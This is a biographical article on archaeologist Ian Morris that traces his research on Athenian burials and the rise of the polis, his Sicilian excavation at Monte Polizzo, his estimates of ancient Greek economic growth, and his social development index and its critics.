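# Ian Morris: from the graves of early Athens to the history of long-run development

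## Education and first research: what Athenian graves say about the city-state

Ian Morris (born 1960) is a British archaeologist and historian who holds the Jean and Rebecca Willard chair in Classics at Stanford University. He became known for a study of who received a proper grave in early Athens. He then taught at Chicago and Stanford, directed an excavation in Sicily, and from 2010 wrote books that compare civilisations over ten thousand years or more. At some point between the burial study and these books, he stopped believing that ancient Greece was unique.

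Morris grew up in Stoke-on-Trent, the decaying centre of the English pottery industry, where his father was a miner and his grandfather a steelworker. In *The Shape of History*, a profile for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, Marc Parry (2013) traces his earliest archaeological experiences to the remains of the old potteries. Morris went to Alleyne's High School, a comprehensive (a state school for children of all abilities) in the nearby town of Stone, and took a first in ancient history and archaeology at Birmingham in 1981. For part of that time he was more interested in heavy metal than in archaeology. In 1979 he sent a demo tape to Iron Maiden, who were looking for a guitarist and would soon be world-famous, but they turned him down. He played professionally in another band, Expozer, and according to Parry he got serious about ancient Greece only after that failed.

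At Cambridge, Morris wrote his doctoral thesis, *Burial and society at Athens, 1100-500 BC* (1985), under Anthony Snodgrass, whose book *The Dark Age of Greece* (1971) was one of the first full surveys of Early Iron Age Greece, from about 1100 to 700 BC. Their field was classical archaeology, the study of ancient Greece and Rome through their material remains. Before the Early Iron Age, kings ruled from palaces such as Mycenae, and their clerks kept accounts on clay tablets. The palaces fell around 1200 BC, and writing disappeared with them. After the Early Iron Age came the polis (plural *poleis*), the self-governing city-state of citizens, of which Athens is the best known. It is hard to learn how the Greeks got from palaces to citizens because nobody wrote anything down for most of the centuries in between and few houses survive, so the evidence is mostly graves.

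### Counting the dead

Archaeologists have found few graves in Athens from the tenth century BC and a great many from the late eighth. Snodgrass used the number of graves as a rough measure of the living population. In *Archaic Greece* (1980) he estimated that the population of Athens and its territory, Attica, may have grown about sevenfold between roughly 780 and 720 BC.

Sevenfold growth in sixty years means a little over 3 per cent a year, which is very fast. In *Demographic and Domestic Economic Change in Early Greece*, Sarah Murray (2017) adopts the ancient historian Walter Scheidel's estimate that the population of Greece probably grew by an average of 0.25 to 0.45 per cent a year between 1000 BC and the fourth century BC. At the top of that range, the population would grow by about 31 per cent in sixty years. Growth can exceed a long-term average for a short period, but a rate seven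 times the top of the range needs an explanation.

In his thesis and the book that grew out of it, *Burial and Ancient Society* (1987), Morris asked whose graves these were. He distinguished the number of people who died from the number who received what he called formal burial, meaning burial with rites in a place that archaeologists can recognise. Other ways of disposing of a body leave little trace, so if the rules about who qualified for a formal grave changed, the count of graves would change even if the population did not.

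Morris approached the problem through child burials. In a society without modern medicine, about half of all deaths are of children, so a cemetery that served a whole community ought to hold about as many children as adults. But in *Iron Age Greece and the meanings of "princely tombs"* (1999), an essay that restates his case for central Greece as a whole, Morris reports that by 900 BC children account for no more than 10 per cent of excavated burials. The only plausible explanation, he argued, is that parents buried children in ways that archaeologists seldom detect. In late eighth-century cemeteries, the ages of the dead are close to what one would expect of an ancient population.

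An invented example shows how this affects the count. Take a town of 1,000 people in which 40 die every year, half of them children. A quarter of the families form an elite, and only they use the cemetery, nearly always for adults. Ten years of this leave 50 adult graves and 5 children's graves. Then the town opens the cemetery to everybody, while its population stays the same. The next ten years leave 400 graves, and an archaeologist who assumed that graves rise in proportion to population would conclude that the town had grown sevenfold. If the town had kept its old rule and grown to 7,000 people, it would have left almost the same number of graves.

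| Invented town | Inhabitants | Adult graves in ten years | Child graves in ten years | All graves | Children's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemetery for the elite only | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 9% |
| Cemetery open to all | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 50% |
| Elite only, larger town | 7,000 | 350 | 35 | 385 | 9% |

Morris sorted the cemeteries of Attica by age structure to distinguish population growth from a change in burial rules. Growth would add graves without much changing their age structure, whereas a change in the rules would alter it. The eighth-century cemeteries changed in the way expected if the rules had changed.

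But the child burials show only that the earlier cemeteries left out most children, not that they left out poor adults, since a community can bury every adult formally and treat its children differently. If the number of adult burials had stayed level while the children's share rose from a tenth to a half, the total would have risen only 1.8 times. The total rose sevenfold, so if that count covers all ages, adult graves increased nearly fourfold, and either there were many more adults or many more of them qualified for formal burial.

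For adults, Morris relied on the appearance of the graves. Nearly all the central Greek graves that archaeologists can firmly date between 1000 and 925 BC hold a few pots and one or two iron objects. Rich and poor are hard to tell apart, and even men and women are poorly distinguished. He read this as the mark of an elite, the *agathoi* or "good" people, who played down differences among themselves and kept everyone else, the *kakoi* or "bad" people, out of the cemetery. Around 750 BC the graves became more varied. Some had rich offerings, some stood under giant painted pots, and in Attica almost every village had its own variant of the usual adult rite. Morris took this variety to mean that the graves now represented the whole range of classes. His reading is reasonable but much weaker than the argument from age, because poor and rich graves can also appear side by side when members of an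 elite start to compete with each other.

Morris accepted that the population grew. His article *Tomb cult and the 'Greek renaissance'* (1988), published a year after the book, lists population growth among the changes of the eighth century. The essay of 1999 adds that settlements became larger and more numerous after 750, but that the number of graves rose faster. The change in burial rules has to explain only the difference between those two increases.

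### From the cemetery to the citizen body

The elite had kept its cemeteries to itself for two centuries or more before it let other people in, and in the book Morris tied this change to the rise of the polis. Burying the *kakoi* with the same rites as the *agathoi* meant treating them as members of one community. The Greeks later used the word polis for a community of that kind, in which ordinary men had political rights. Few other historians date the political rise of the common people so early.

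The essay on princely tombs gives the fullest account of how it might have happened. Morris argued that population, trade and warfare were increasing all round the Mediterranean in the eighth century, and that the outcome in each place depended on who already held power. In Assyria, provincial governors broke away from the crown until a strong king, Tiglath-Pileser III, regained control of them after 745. In central Italy, warlords became aristocrats and were buried with gold and bronze. In central Greece, ambitious men faced an older elite whose code was that nobody should stand out. That elite won, but the fight divided it, and the division between it and the lower classes broke down. The idea of a ruling group of equals survived, and the group came to include all adult male citizens.

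The graves after 750 fit this story fairly well. At first, expensive offerings multiplied, which Morris explained as old families trying to set themselves apart from the newcomers. By 700 most of the emerging city-states had given this up. They buried their dead in large, plain cemeteries along the roads out of town, and the rich spent their money at the sanctuaries of the gods instead. Early Greek poetry, which begins around 700, contains a strong strand of what he called "middling" thought, hostile to luxury and to men who set themselves above their neighbours. Athens fits less well, because on Morris's account formal burial opened up there only for a time and became a privilege again for much of the seventh and sixth centuries.

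Morris's treatment of Lefkandi, on the island of Euboea, shows how far he was prepared to go in reading graves by their local meaning. Excavators there found a double burial from about 1000 to 950 BC, when other Greeks were burying their dead with a couple of pots. The cremated bones of a man lay in a Cypriot bronze urn that was already some two hundred years old. Next to him lay a woman wearing gold, including a Babylonian collar a thousand years older than the grave. Four horses lay in a pit nearby. The burials were inside a building fifty metres long, which the mourners later turned into a mound.

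The grave looks like the tomb of a king. Morris thought that it was the funeral of a hero in the Greek sense, a man believed to have joined a lost race of demigods when he died. Anybody could pray to a hero for help, so his descendants could not keep his glory to themselves, and the grandest burial in the region did surprisingly little to found a dynasty. Morris called his reconstruction of these centuries conjectural, "given such poor evidence". A row of plain graves is no more straightforward as evidence of a closed elite than the richest grave in Greece is as evidence of a ruler. Morris had warned other archaeologists against inferring the structure of a society directly from its burials, yet his step from uniform graves to the *agathoi* comes close to doing that.

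### The critics

*Burial and Ancient Society* received at least a dozen reviews from scholars in several fields. The prehistorian Richard Bradley (1988) reviewed it in *Antiquity*, and Robert Garland (1989) reviewed it for classicists in the *Classical Review*, under the title "Burial and the Polis".

One difficulty with Morris's argument is that it depends on a large class of people whose bodies archaeologists do not find and nobody can count. The Greeks certainly disposed of some bodies without a funeral. Astrid Lindenlauf (2001), who calls Morris's concept of non-formal burial influential, discusses evidence for bodies left to scavenging animals, thrown into the sea, or dropped into pits and natural clefts without rites. But this evidence does not show that poor Athenians were normally treated this way in 850 BC.

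The missing people may also have had proper graves that nobody has dug up. Maximilian Rönnberg starts from this possibility in *Reinterpreting the Diachronic Variations in the Numbers of Burials* (2021). Athenians buried their dead in several kinds of place, and archaeologists may find some kinds far more often than others. A big cemetery beside a road, for example, is easier to find than a few graves scattered among houses. If Athenians moved their burials to places where graves are more often found, the count would rise without any change in the population or in who was thought to deserve a funeral. Rönnberg follows the different kinds of burial site through time, using the Kerameikos cemetery and the area that later became the Agora, the main square, as a case study. His proposal has the advantage over Morris's of also explaining where the graves are. But a change of location would not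 by itself explain why children's graves reappear, unless adults and children had previously been buried in different kinds of place.

Cynthia Patterson's article "'Citizen Cemeteries' in Classical Athens?" (*Classical Quarterly*, 2006) disputes a later part of the argument, the idea that a place in an Athenian cemetery was a mark of citizenship. This can be checked for the Classical period, the fifth and fourth centuries BC, because gravestones by then carry names. The stones of resident foreigners stand in the same cemeteries as those of citizens. If formal burial did not track citizenship in the period with inscriptions, it is riskier to assume that it tracked membership of the community three centuries earlier, when there are none. The objection applies to Morris's interpretation of the age figures, not the figures themselves.

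In *The Archaeology of Ancestors* (1991), Morris reopened the argument over a general theory on which his approach in the book relies. The American archaeologist Arthur Saxe had claimed that formal cemeteries appear where groups use descent from the dead to support their hold on scarce resources such as land. If Saxe was right, a cemetery by its nature shows who belongs to the group, and it makes sense to ask whom it excludes. Morris returned to the book itself in *“Burial and ancient society” after ten years* (1998), a paper he had first given at a conference in Lyon.

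In the 1990s several scholars began to describe gradual change in the eighth century, where Snodgrass and Morris had seen a sharp break. John Papadopoulos went furthest. According to Murray, he sees the Dark Age as largely the invention of a Cambridge school, in which he includes both Snodgrass and Morris. Murray is not persuaded, and complains that those who deny a population collapse seldom offer testable figures. Morris (2005) conceded that thirty years of fieldwork had made changes to Snodgrass's framework inevitable. More recently, Alexandra Alexandridou (2016), in *Funerary Variability in Late Eighth-Century B.C.E. Attica*, found more variation between burial sites than in any earlier period. Most adults were inhumed, but by no means everywhere. Morris had noticed the same variety, but scholars still dispute whether it reflects the birth of a citizen community.

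The question remains unsettled, but the thesis has lasted unusually well. John Bintliff (1999), in *The Origins and Nature of the Greek City-State*, found the reanalysis of early Athens "very convincing". In 2021 Rönnberg, who aimed to replace the thesis, still called it the most popular explanation so far. Its negative claim, that graves are a weak guide to population, has probably had the widest influence. Murray gives as one reason for this weakness that only some sections of society may have received burials that archaeologists can see, and she estimates the population of early Greece mainly from other evidence.

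### Beyond Athens

*Death-Ritual and Social Structure in Classical Antiquity* (1992) applied the method beyond Athens to the wider Greek and Roman world. Its premise is that rituals help create a social order as well as reflect it. Morris set out five things to examine in any body of burials: the types of grave and object, their dates, the contexts in which people deposited them, their arrangement in space, and the age and sex of the dead. A reviewer for the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* (1993) admired the book but thought he treated the five too briefly, given how disputed each one is.

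Most of the book consists of case studies. In one, Morris compared the Roman Empire's change from cremation to burying the body whole with changes in European funerals since 1900. In another, he tested Michael Vickers's claim that the white-painted oil flasks Athenians placed in graves were cheap imitations of ivory ones. He compared cremations and inhumations of the same date from two Athenian cemeteries, using standard tests of statistical significance. The reviewer judged that the results refuted Vickers and confirmed that Athenians of the fifth and fourth centuries buried their dead frugally.

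Morris's work on Athens is most closely related to his chapter on Vroulia, a small farming settlement on Rhodes. The Danish archaeologist K. F. Kinch had excavated and recorded the site well in the 1900s, but scholars had since ignored it. Morris mapped the types of grave and worked out the likely ages of the dead without any study of their bones. He concluded that funerals there depended on age and descent, while the layout of the houses put the community's claims above those of its families. These conclusions assume that Kinch grouped the graves correctly, and a review in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* suggested a statistical check of whether the data would produce the same groups.

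The book's chapter on skeletons has few Greek and Roman examples, because classical archaeologists had published enormous numbers of graves but very few of the bodies in them. Morris had to draw much of his material from research on other parts of the world. The gap was also awkward for him because his argument about Athens five years earlier had depended on the ages of the dead.

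## Chicago, Stanford and the excavation at Monte Polizzo

After his doctorate, Morris held a research fellowship at Jesus College, Cambridge. In 1987, the year *Burial and Ancient Society* came out, he moved to the University of Chicago, where he taught history and classics and became an associate professor. Stanford hired him in 1995 as Jean and Rebecca Willard Professor. He still holds the chair, according to *Ian Morris*, his affiliated faculty profile at Stanford's Europe Center.

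At Stanford he chaired the classics department, directed the Social Science History Institute and served as senior associate dean of humanities and sciences. He also co-founded the Stanford Archaeology Center and directed it for two terms. American universities tend to scatter their archaeologists among departments of anthropology, classics and art history, but the centre put Stanford's in one building with geologists and geneticists. Morris had stepped down as director by the time Stanford Magazine described the centre in *Remnants of Things Past* (2006). His colleague David DeGusta had by then spent three years gathering the university's scattered human and animal bones in a single laboratory.

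Morris had dug in Britain and Greece before he went to Sicily. In 2000 he was preparing to publish the Iron Age remains from Lerna, in the Argolid region of southern Greece, according to the bookseller Abbey's author note for his *Archaeology as Cultural History*. American archaeologists had excavated Lerna in the 1950s for its Bronze Age buildings and stored the finds from later periods. The Iron Age material suited Morris because it came largely from graves. German soldiers had cut trenches through a cemetery there during the Second World War, and the Americans later excavated fifteen tombs, most of them from roughly 850 to 750 BC.

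In the end another archaeologist, Brice Erickson, published the material in 2018. In *Lerna*, a review of his volume, Rotroff (2019) reports his conclusion that the villagers expressed a separate identity through their burial customs while using pottery indistinguishable from that of Argos, the nearby city. This complicates inferring membership of a political community from graves, as Morris had done at Athens, because the pottery at Lerna does not show the separate identity that the graves do.

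### A mountain between three peoples

Monte Polizzo is a group of connected ridges in western Sicily, about 725 metres high and some 20 kilometres from the coast. In the sixth century BC, a town of the Elymians, one of the island's native peoples, covered 20 to 25 hectares of it. The largest Elymian town, Segesta, was just to the north. The Phoenicians, seafarers from what is now Lebanon, had a settlement to the west at Motya, and the Greeks had one on the south coast at Selinus. Its location near both colonies makes Monte Polizzo especially well suited to studying how the arrival of colonists affected native Sicilians.

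The Stanford dig was part of a larger international project. Sandström (2021), who worked on the Scandinavian side from 2006, recounts its history in *Encountering Environments*. The Sicilian archaeologist Vincenzo Tusa uncovered a sixth-century house on the mountain in the 1970s. In 1996 his son Sebastiano Tusa and Kristian Kristiansen of Gothenburg started the project to investigate a whole Elymian settlement, including its plants and animals. Scandinavian teams began to dig houses on the western ridge in 1998, and Michael Kolb of Northern Illinois University surveyed the surrounding land.

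At other native hill towns, such as Polizzello and Colle Madore, archaeologists had found that religious activity centred on the highest point, so in 2000 the project invited Morris to excavate the summit, or acropolis. Michael Shanks, also of Stanford, had joined in 1998 to oversee the finds. In notes on a Stanford website, Shanks recalls that he left two years later because he could not meet any of his main research aims. He adds that Morris found the excavation "much more fruitful".

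Within a few years the acropolis dig had become one of the largest in the western Mediterranean. The teams in the wider collaboration had planned to combine their results in one database, but according to Sandström this proved too difficult, and the collaboration split into three separate projects.

Sources differ on when the dig ended. Carnegie Council's *Ian Morris* dates his directorship from 2000 through 2006, and Sandström gives the same years for the work on the acropolis, but The Europe Center gives 2007 as the end date. The team stopped digging after the 2006 season but continued to analyse a backlog of finds, so the later date probably includes a year spent studying them.

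### The acropolis

Morris and his colleagues published a preliminary report on each of the first five seasons in the *Memoirs of the American Academy in Rome*. The lengths of the reports give some idea of how quickly the work grew. Morris, Blake and Jackman (2001) covered the 2000 season in 19 pages, Morris, Jackman and Blake (2002) covered the 2001 season in 46, and Morris, Jackman and Garnand (2004) covered the 2003 season in 83. The team dug in several zones at once and returned to them year after year, so the results are easier to follow by date of construction than by season.

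The oldest deposits date from the eighth century BC. They include a pit full of cooking pots and a large storage jar set into the bedrock. Morris suggested that a village of two to five hectares stood on the mountain in the early seventh century, and that later builders destroyed most of it when they cut terraces into the slopes.

Around 600 BC the inhabitants built a room on the western slope for preparing food. When it burnt down, before 575, it contained a storage jar, a mortar, a grindstone and drinking cups from Corinth and Ionia, the Greek coast of what is now Turkey. Higher up, between 600 and 575, they built a rectangular building 6.6 metres wide and at least 12 metres long, divided into four rooms and two small chambers. They took its walls down around 550, spread a clay floor over the remains and dug pits into it, which they filled with ash, broken cups and animal bones. The excavators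 interpreted the building as religious.

At about that time the centre of worship seems to have moved to the summit, where a round building 6.4 metres across had been built sometime between 575 and 550. It had three small chambers, with pits and a clay hearth. Outside it the team found a strip of paving, a small upright stone and a rectangular block structure with traces of burning on top, probably an altar. Storerooms nearby held the clay supports of a loom and jars for transporting goods by sea, some Etruscan and some Punic (from the Phoenician settlements of the west). In *Feasting the Community*, a study of several Sicilian hilltops, Ferrer Martín (2013) counts seven phases of construction on this one in about a century.

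Between 525 and 500 the worshippers sealed the pits and the hearth and left no complete object behind. This orderly departure is hard to reconcile with the evidence from the rest of the town. Sandström dates the burning and abandonment of the houses on the western ridge to about 550, and a magnetic survey by members of the Stanford team suggested that fire had also destroyed nearly every building on the eastern ridge. If both sets of dates are right, the sanctuary was at its largest just after the town around it had gone. People may have come from elsewhere to worship on the mountain, or one set of dates may be wrong by a generation. Sandström treats the acropolis dates after 550 as provisional because they rest on preliminary reports, and an earlier estimate for one of the houses, 550 to 525, would close much of the gap.

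### Deer, cups and the question of Greek influence

The animal bones are the most striking find. Ferrer Martín compares bones from the summit, which the Stanford team published, with bones from two houses that the Scandinavians excavated. The table shows how many fragments specialists could assign to a species with certainty, and each animal's share of them.

| Animal | Acropolis, zone A | House 1 | House 2 |
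|---|---|---|---|
| Red deer | 1,367 (64%) | 13 (3%) | 2 (2%) |
| Sheep or goat | 411 (19%) | 252 (51%) | 46 (49%) |
| Pig | 208 (10%) | 109 (22%) | 15 (16%) |
| Cattle | 157 (7%) | 119 (24%) | 31 (33%) |
| Dog and horse | 0 | 2 (under 1%) | 0 |
| All | 2,143 | 495 | 94 |

The people of Monte Polizzo ate farm animals at home, but the animal remains identified on the summit came mainly from deer. The share of deer there falls to about 40 per cent if one includes 1,301 fragments that could be identified only by the size of the animal, which is still many times the share in the houses. In a neighbouring part of the acropolis, deer made up 84 per cent.

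The count probably overstates how many deer died there. Much of the burnt material around the altar consists of antlers and teeth. An antler breaks into many pieces, and some may have been collected from the forest floor, since stags shed their antlers every year. Long bones, which carry most of the meat, are scarce. Ferrer Martín infers that people cut up the animals on the summit and probably cooked them there, but ate most of the meat elsewhere, perhaps in the houses or on open ground nearby where those without access to the sanctuary could gather.

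This matters for the old scholarly view that Sicily was Hellenised after the colonists arrived, with native people gradually taking up Greek habits. The favourite evidence was imported wine cups, which seemed to show that the natives had learned to drink as Greeks did. Monte Polizzo has plenty of Greek cups, but the imports on Sicilian hilltops always turn up alongside local vessels, and people had feasted together at Sicilian ritual sites for more than a thousand years before any Greek colony existed. It is also uncertain what the cups held. Morris and Sebastiano Tusa thought, from the shapes of the older vessels, that beer and mead were still the main drinks at the start of the first millennium BC. Most scholars accept that wine had replaced them by the sixth century, though Ferrer Martín points out that there are few plant remains to confirm it.

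The buildings are just as mixed. The round sanctuary is in a native style that was no longer used for houses, while the upright stone beside it follows a foreign tradition. Ferrer Martín, who was working in Stanford's classics department when she published her study, concludes that native communities adopted foreign things that suited them and gave them new meanings. The evidence supports her view over the simple version of Hellenisation, in which natives copied Greeks. It does less to explain why particular people wanted Greek cups, or to show whether the newcomers' power limited the natives' choices.

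Sandström makes a similar case from trade. The houses contained about forty imported transport jars, which some scholars have explained as gifts from Greek or Phoenician elites. She argues that the Elymians traded for such goods themselves, and considers wool and gypsum as possible exports. In HeritageDaily (2021) she describes the Elymians as "independent actors with their own agendas, tastes and preferences". But wool and gypsum leave little trace at their destination, so only the imports are directly visible.

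In his 2003 article "Mediterraneanization", Morris criticised how historians had come to describe the ancient Mediterranean, as a fluid world in which everyone was connected to everyone else. He thought this picture was too static and owed something to the excitement about globalisation in the 1990s. He preferred to ask how connections grew over time and who gained or lost from them.

No full publication of the acropolis finds had appeared by 2021, fifteen years after the digging stopped. Sandström had to rely on preliminary reports for the 2000 to 2004 seasons, an article in Italian by Morris and Tusa, and a 2007 study of one trench between the summit and the houses. Other archaeologists have made good use of the reports, but the sanctuary will be hard to date conclusively until the pottery is published in full.

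### From ritual to living standards

The dig was mostly about ritual, but Morris's own research was shifting towards economics. *Ian Morris*, a profile from Stanford's King Center on Global Development, describes his career as moving from the rise of the Greek city-state to ancient economics and then to global history.

*Archaeology as Cultural History* (2000) belongs mainly to the first of these stages. In it, Morris argued that archaeologists should write cultural history, using objects and texts together. He contrasted the "middling" outlook of early Greek poetry with a rival one, whose followers claimed a special closeness to the gods, the heroes of the past and the rich kingdoms of the East. He traced the Greek ideal of equality among male citizens to the struggle between these outlooks, and looked for evidence of both in graves, houses and sanctuaries.

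The same houses can also show how well people lived. For a generation most ancient historians had followed Moses Finley, who argued in *The Ancient Economy* (1973) that Greeks and Romans cared more about status than profit and that their economies grew little. Morris wrote the foreword to a new edition in 1999. In his 2004 article "Economic Growth in Ancient Greece", he asked how much the Greek economy had grown between 800 and 300 BC.

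There are no national accounts for ancient Greece and very few records of wages, so Morris turned to physical remains. He collected plans of excavated houses and compared their typical size across periods. In the eighth century many families lived in a single room. By the fourth century an ordinary town house had a tiled roof and several rooms around a courtyard, and covered several times the area. He also compared height and age at death from skeletons. These suggested more modest gains, but few skeletons had been published, so the samples were small.

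Morris concluded that consumption per person rose by about half over the five centuries and may have nearly doubled. That is roughly 0.1 per cent a year, too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime. But the population was also growing, and at the long-term rates that Murray adopts from Scheidel, it would have multiplied by between three and nine over five centuries. Total consumption would then have grown at least fivefold, and perhaps almost twentyfold.

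Inferring consumption from house size is the weakest part of the calculation. Poor people spend most of their income on food, and nobody can eat five times as much as their ancestors, so total consumption grows much less than house size. How much less depends partly on housing's share of consumption, which no ancient source gives. If housing makes up a tenth of what a family consumes and grows fivefold while everything else grows by a tenth, total consumption rises by 49 per cent. The rise is only 30 per cent if housing starts at a twentieth, and 88 per cent if it starts at a fifth.

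There are also doubts about the houses themselves. Many of the well-preserved fourth-century houses come from one city, Olynthus in northern Greece, which Philip II of Macedon destroyed in 348 BC. It was a planned town with generous plots, and may have been more comfortable than most. The poorest dwellings of any period are the least likely to survive. Bigger houses may also have held more people, including slaves, whose living standards can't be judged from the size of their owner's house. And because the comparison starts around 800 BC, when Greece was still poor after the fall of the palaces, part of the growth was recovery. These objections weaken the exact figures more than the direction of change. They could explain away the whole increase only if the surviving houses were misleading in much the same way across many sites.

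*The Cambridge Economic History of the Greco-Roman World* (2007), which Morris edited with Walter Scheidel and the Roman historian Richard Saller, made questions of this kind central to the subject. The editors took from the economist Douglass North the idea that economic history should explain both the structure and the performance of economies. Finley had written mostly about structure. For the main periods of Greek and Roman history, the volume has separate chapters on production, distribution and consumption, so that readers can compare how well people lived at different times. Morris wrote the chapter on Early Iron Age Greece, the period of the graves he had studied at the start of his career.

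## Why the West Rules—For Now and the measurement of social development

When Morris began his doctorate he still thought, as many classicists did, that the Greeks had set the West on a distinct path. Anthropologists he met at Cambridge "openly laughed at the quaint notion that Greek culture was unique", he recalled in *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010). The sociologist Ricardo Duchesne (2011) later quoted this line against him. As Morris studied more of the past, he found more parallels between Western history and that of other regions. His essay on princely tombs had already compared the Greeks with Assyria and Italy, and the 2010 book compared the whole of the West with China and Japan over some 15,000 years.

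Historians had been arguing about Western dominance since the eighteenth century. Some held that culture, climate or race had destined Europe to lead since antiquity or earlier. Others, especially after the economic rise of East Asia, thought Europe had pulled ahead only around 1800, and partly by luck. Morris (2013), in *The Measure of Civilization*, complained that the two sides often seemed to be "talking past one another". They defined their terms differently and used different kinds of evidence, so they did not agree on what needed explaining. He thought measuring how developed each region was at each date would at least establish when the West had been ahead.

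### Maps, not chaps

Morris argued that people are much the same everywhere, so societies develop along similar lines and the differences between them come from geography. Parry reports his slogan for this as "maps, not chaps". In what Morris calls the Morris Theorem, change comes from "lazy, greedy, frightened people" looking for easier, more profitable and safer ways of doing things.

The effects of geography also change as societies develop. For most of history, Portugal, Spain, France and Britain were at a disadvantage because they stuck out into the Atlantic, far from the centres of wealth. Once Europeans had guns and ocean-going ships, the same position let them reach, plunder and colonise the Americas more easily than the Chinese could. In Morris's account, the Atlantic trade then raised new practical questions about measurement, navigation and nature, and the scientific revolution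 grew out of the answers.

Morris defined East and West by descent from two early centres of farming. Western societies grew out of the Hilly Flanks, an arc of upland around the headwaters of the Tigris and Euphrates, where people began to domesticate plants and animals around 9500 BC. Eastern societies grew out of the land between the Yellow and Yangzi rivers, where farming began about two thousand years later. This definition places pharaonic Egypt and the caliphate of Baghdad in the West, along with classical Athens.

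Morris compared only the core of each region, meaning its most developed part at a given date. The Western core stayed at the eastern end of the Mediterranean until about AD 1400, except under the Roman Empire, when it shifted towards Italy. It then moved to western Europe and, by 2000, to the United States. The Eastern core remained in China until the nineteenth century and had moved to Japan by 1900.

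### Building the index

Morris defined social development as a society's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done. He measured it by four traits: energy capture, organisation, information technology and war-making capacity. He used the size of the largest city as a proxy for organisation, because feeding, policing and supplying a big city requires it. He insisted that a high score does not make a society better or happier.

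The technical appendix, *Social Development* (Morris 2010), explains how the scores are calculated. The region that did best on a trait in the year 2000 receives 250 points for it, and every other score is in proportion. Americans captured about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day in 2000, so the West receives 250 points for energy. The Japanese captured 104,000, which gives the East 113 points (104,000 / 230,000 × 250). The East leads on city size, with 250 points for Tokyo's 26.7 million people and 156 for the West, based on New York's 16.7 million. Morris weighted the traits equally because he saw no good reason to favor one, and no reason to think any other weighting would hold for the whole period.

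Energy capture covers food, fuel and raw materials. People can eat only so much, but they can keep adding houses, clothes, tools and heating. Morris therefore rejected the economist Gregory Clark's claim that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BC. He thought Clark had considered only food. Morris's estimates of Greek growth had also relied on the slow accumulation of things other than food, especially bigger houses.

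Good energy statistics go back only to the nineteenth century in the West and the twentieth in the East, so Morris worked backwards from them. For 1800 he put Western energy capture at 38,000 kilocalories, made up of roughly 7,000 from fossil fuels, 6,000 from food and animal feed, and 25,000 from wood and other plant and animal materials. He next estimated energy capture for the Roman Empire, where he could draw on economic historians' estimates of consumption, and then for the hunter-gatherers of the late Ice Age, who had so few possessions that their energy use is fairly easy to guess. He filled in the periods in between last, using excavated crops and tools, modern peoples with similar technology, and traces of ancient pollution in ice cores and peat bogs. His starting point for what was normal was an unsourced diagram with six data points that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in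 1971.

| Date | Western core | Kilocalories per person per day | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BC | Hilly Flanks | 4,000 | 4 |
| 3000 BC | Egypt | 12,000 | 13 |
| 1000 BC | Egypt | 20,000 | 22 |
| AD 100 | Central Mediterranean | 31,000 | 34 |
| AD 800 | Egypt, Syria and Iraq | 25,000 | 27 |
| 1500 | Atlantic coast of Europe | 27,000 | 29 |
| 1800 | France and Britain | 38,000 | 41 |
| 1900 | Germany, France, Britain, USA | 92,000 | 100 |
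| 2000 | USA | 230,000 | 250 |

Morris first put this material on his website, in an appendix of about 80,000 words. *The Measure of Civilization* is a revised and expanded version. His model was *Time on the Cross* (1974), in which Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued in one volume that American slavery had been economically efficient and gave their statistics in a second. Critics had used the second volume to attack the first, and Morris said he wanted to give his own critics the ammunition they needed.

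### Who was ahead, and how sure the answer is

The West scores higher for about 90 per cent of the time since the Ice Age. The East overtook it around AD 550 and stayed ahead until the 1770s. Morris used this result to argue against both the view that Greek culture guaranteed Western dominance, since the East led for twelve centuries, and the view that the West's lead is a recent accident, since the West was ahead for so long before AD 550.

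The 90 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. Most of those years were in prehistory, when the West led mainly because it had started farming earlier. The East was ahead for about 60 per cent of the last two thousand years.

Morris assumed that his scores contained errors and asked how large they would have to be to undermine his argument. He raised every Western score by 10 per cent and lowered every Eastern one by the same amount, then did the reverse, and repeated both tests at 20 per cent. The East's medieval lead survives a 10 per cent change but not a 20 per cent one. Around 1100, under the Song dynasty, China scored about 42 points and the West about 31. Shifting both scores by 10 per cent in the West's favour gives roughly 38 and 34, while a 20 per cent shift gives 34 and 37. The date when the West regained the lead is much less certain. Morris put it at 1771, but his energy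 estimates for 1800 are 38,000 kilocalories in the West and 36,000 in the East, and an error of 10 per cent in either could reverse the order.

### Pomeranz and the problem of one scale

The most searching criticism came from Kenneth Pomeranz, a historian of China and a leading proponent of the view that Europe pulled ahead late. In *How Big Should Historians Think?*, Pomeranz (2011) accepted that a rough index was better than none and could not think of four traits clearly better than Morris's. His main objection was to using one scale for all periods. If a nuclear arsenal is worth 250 points, no army before the industrial age can earn even one. In 1800 the 6 per cent gap in energy capture between West and East was worth about two points, more than four times what the West gained for all its military progress from 3000 BC, before chariots or iron weapons, to the age of Napoleon.

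Energy makes up 75 to 90 per cent of most scores before the industrial revolution, and Pomeranz doubted that it was a reliable enough measure to count for so much. In 2008 Canadians used twice as much energy per person as the Japanese, and North Koreans nearly twice as much as Filipinos, but they were not twice as able to get things done. Energy use also depends on climate, diet and the efficiency of machines. In Morris's estimates the gap between East and West was still under two to one in 1900, so every change of lead in the index falls within the range where Pomeranz thinks energy is a poor guide.

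Morris had partly anticipated this. He showed that an index of energy alone gives much the same picture, with the East ahead from about 550 to 1750, and argued that any plausible set of traits would do the same because the traits mostly rise and fall together. He kept the other three because of the twentieth century, when energy capture per person little more than doubled while war-making capacity rose fiftyfold and information technology eightyfold. This defends the general shape of the curve well, but it does not help with the narrow gaps, since the other three traits add very little to the index before 1800 and so cannot correct an error in the energy estimates.

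Later work supports Morris's point that traits move together. Peter Turchin and colleagues (2018) coded 414 past societies from 30 regions for nine characteristics, including population, government, writing and money. A single underlying dimension accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. This makes it more reasonable to sum up a society's scale and complexity in one number, though the study did not test Morris's scores. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee had already used the index more simply, opening *The Second Machine Age* (2014) with Morris's curve to show how little anything before the steam engine had changed it. That reading is fairly safe, because no likely error in the early scores could hide a rise as large as the one that followed.

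Pomeranz would have preferred separate indices for shorter periods, and he wanted to call what Morris measured "power", since much of Morris's argument concerns who could defeat whom. Morris declined the name because the sociologist Michael Mann already used "social power" for something else. But he agreed that no single index could answer every question and hoped that other scholars would design their own.

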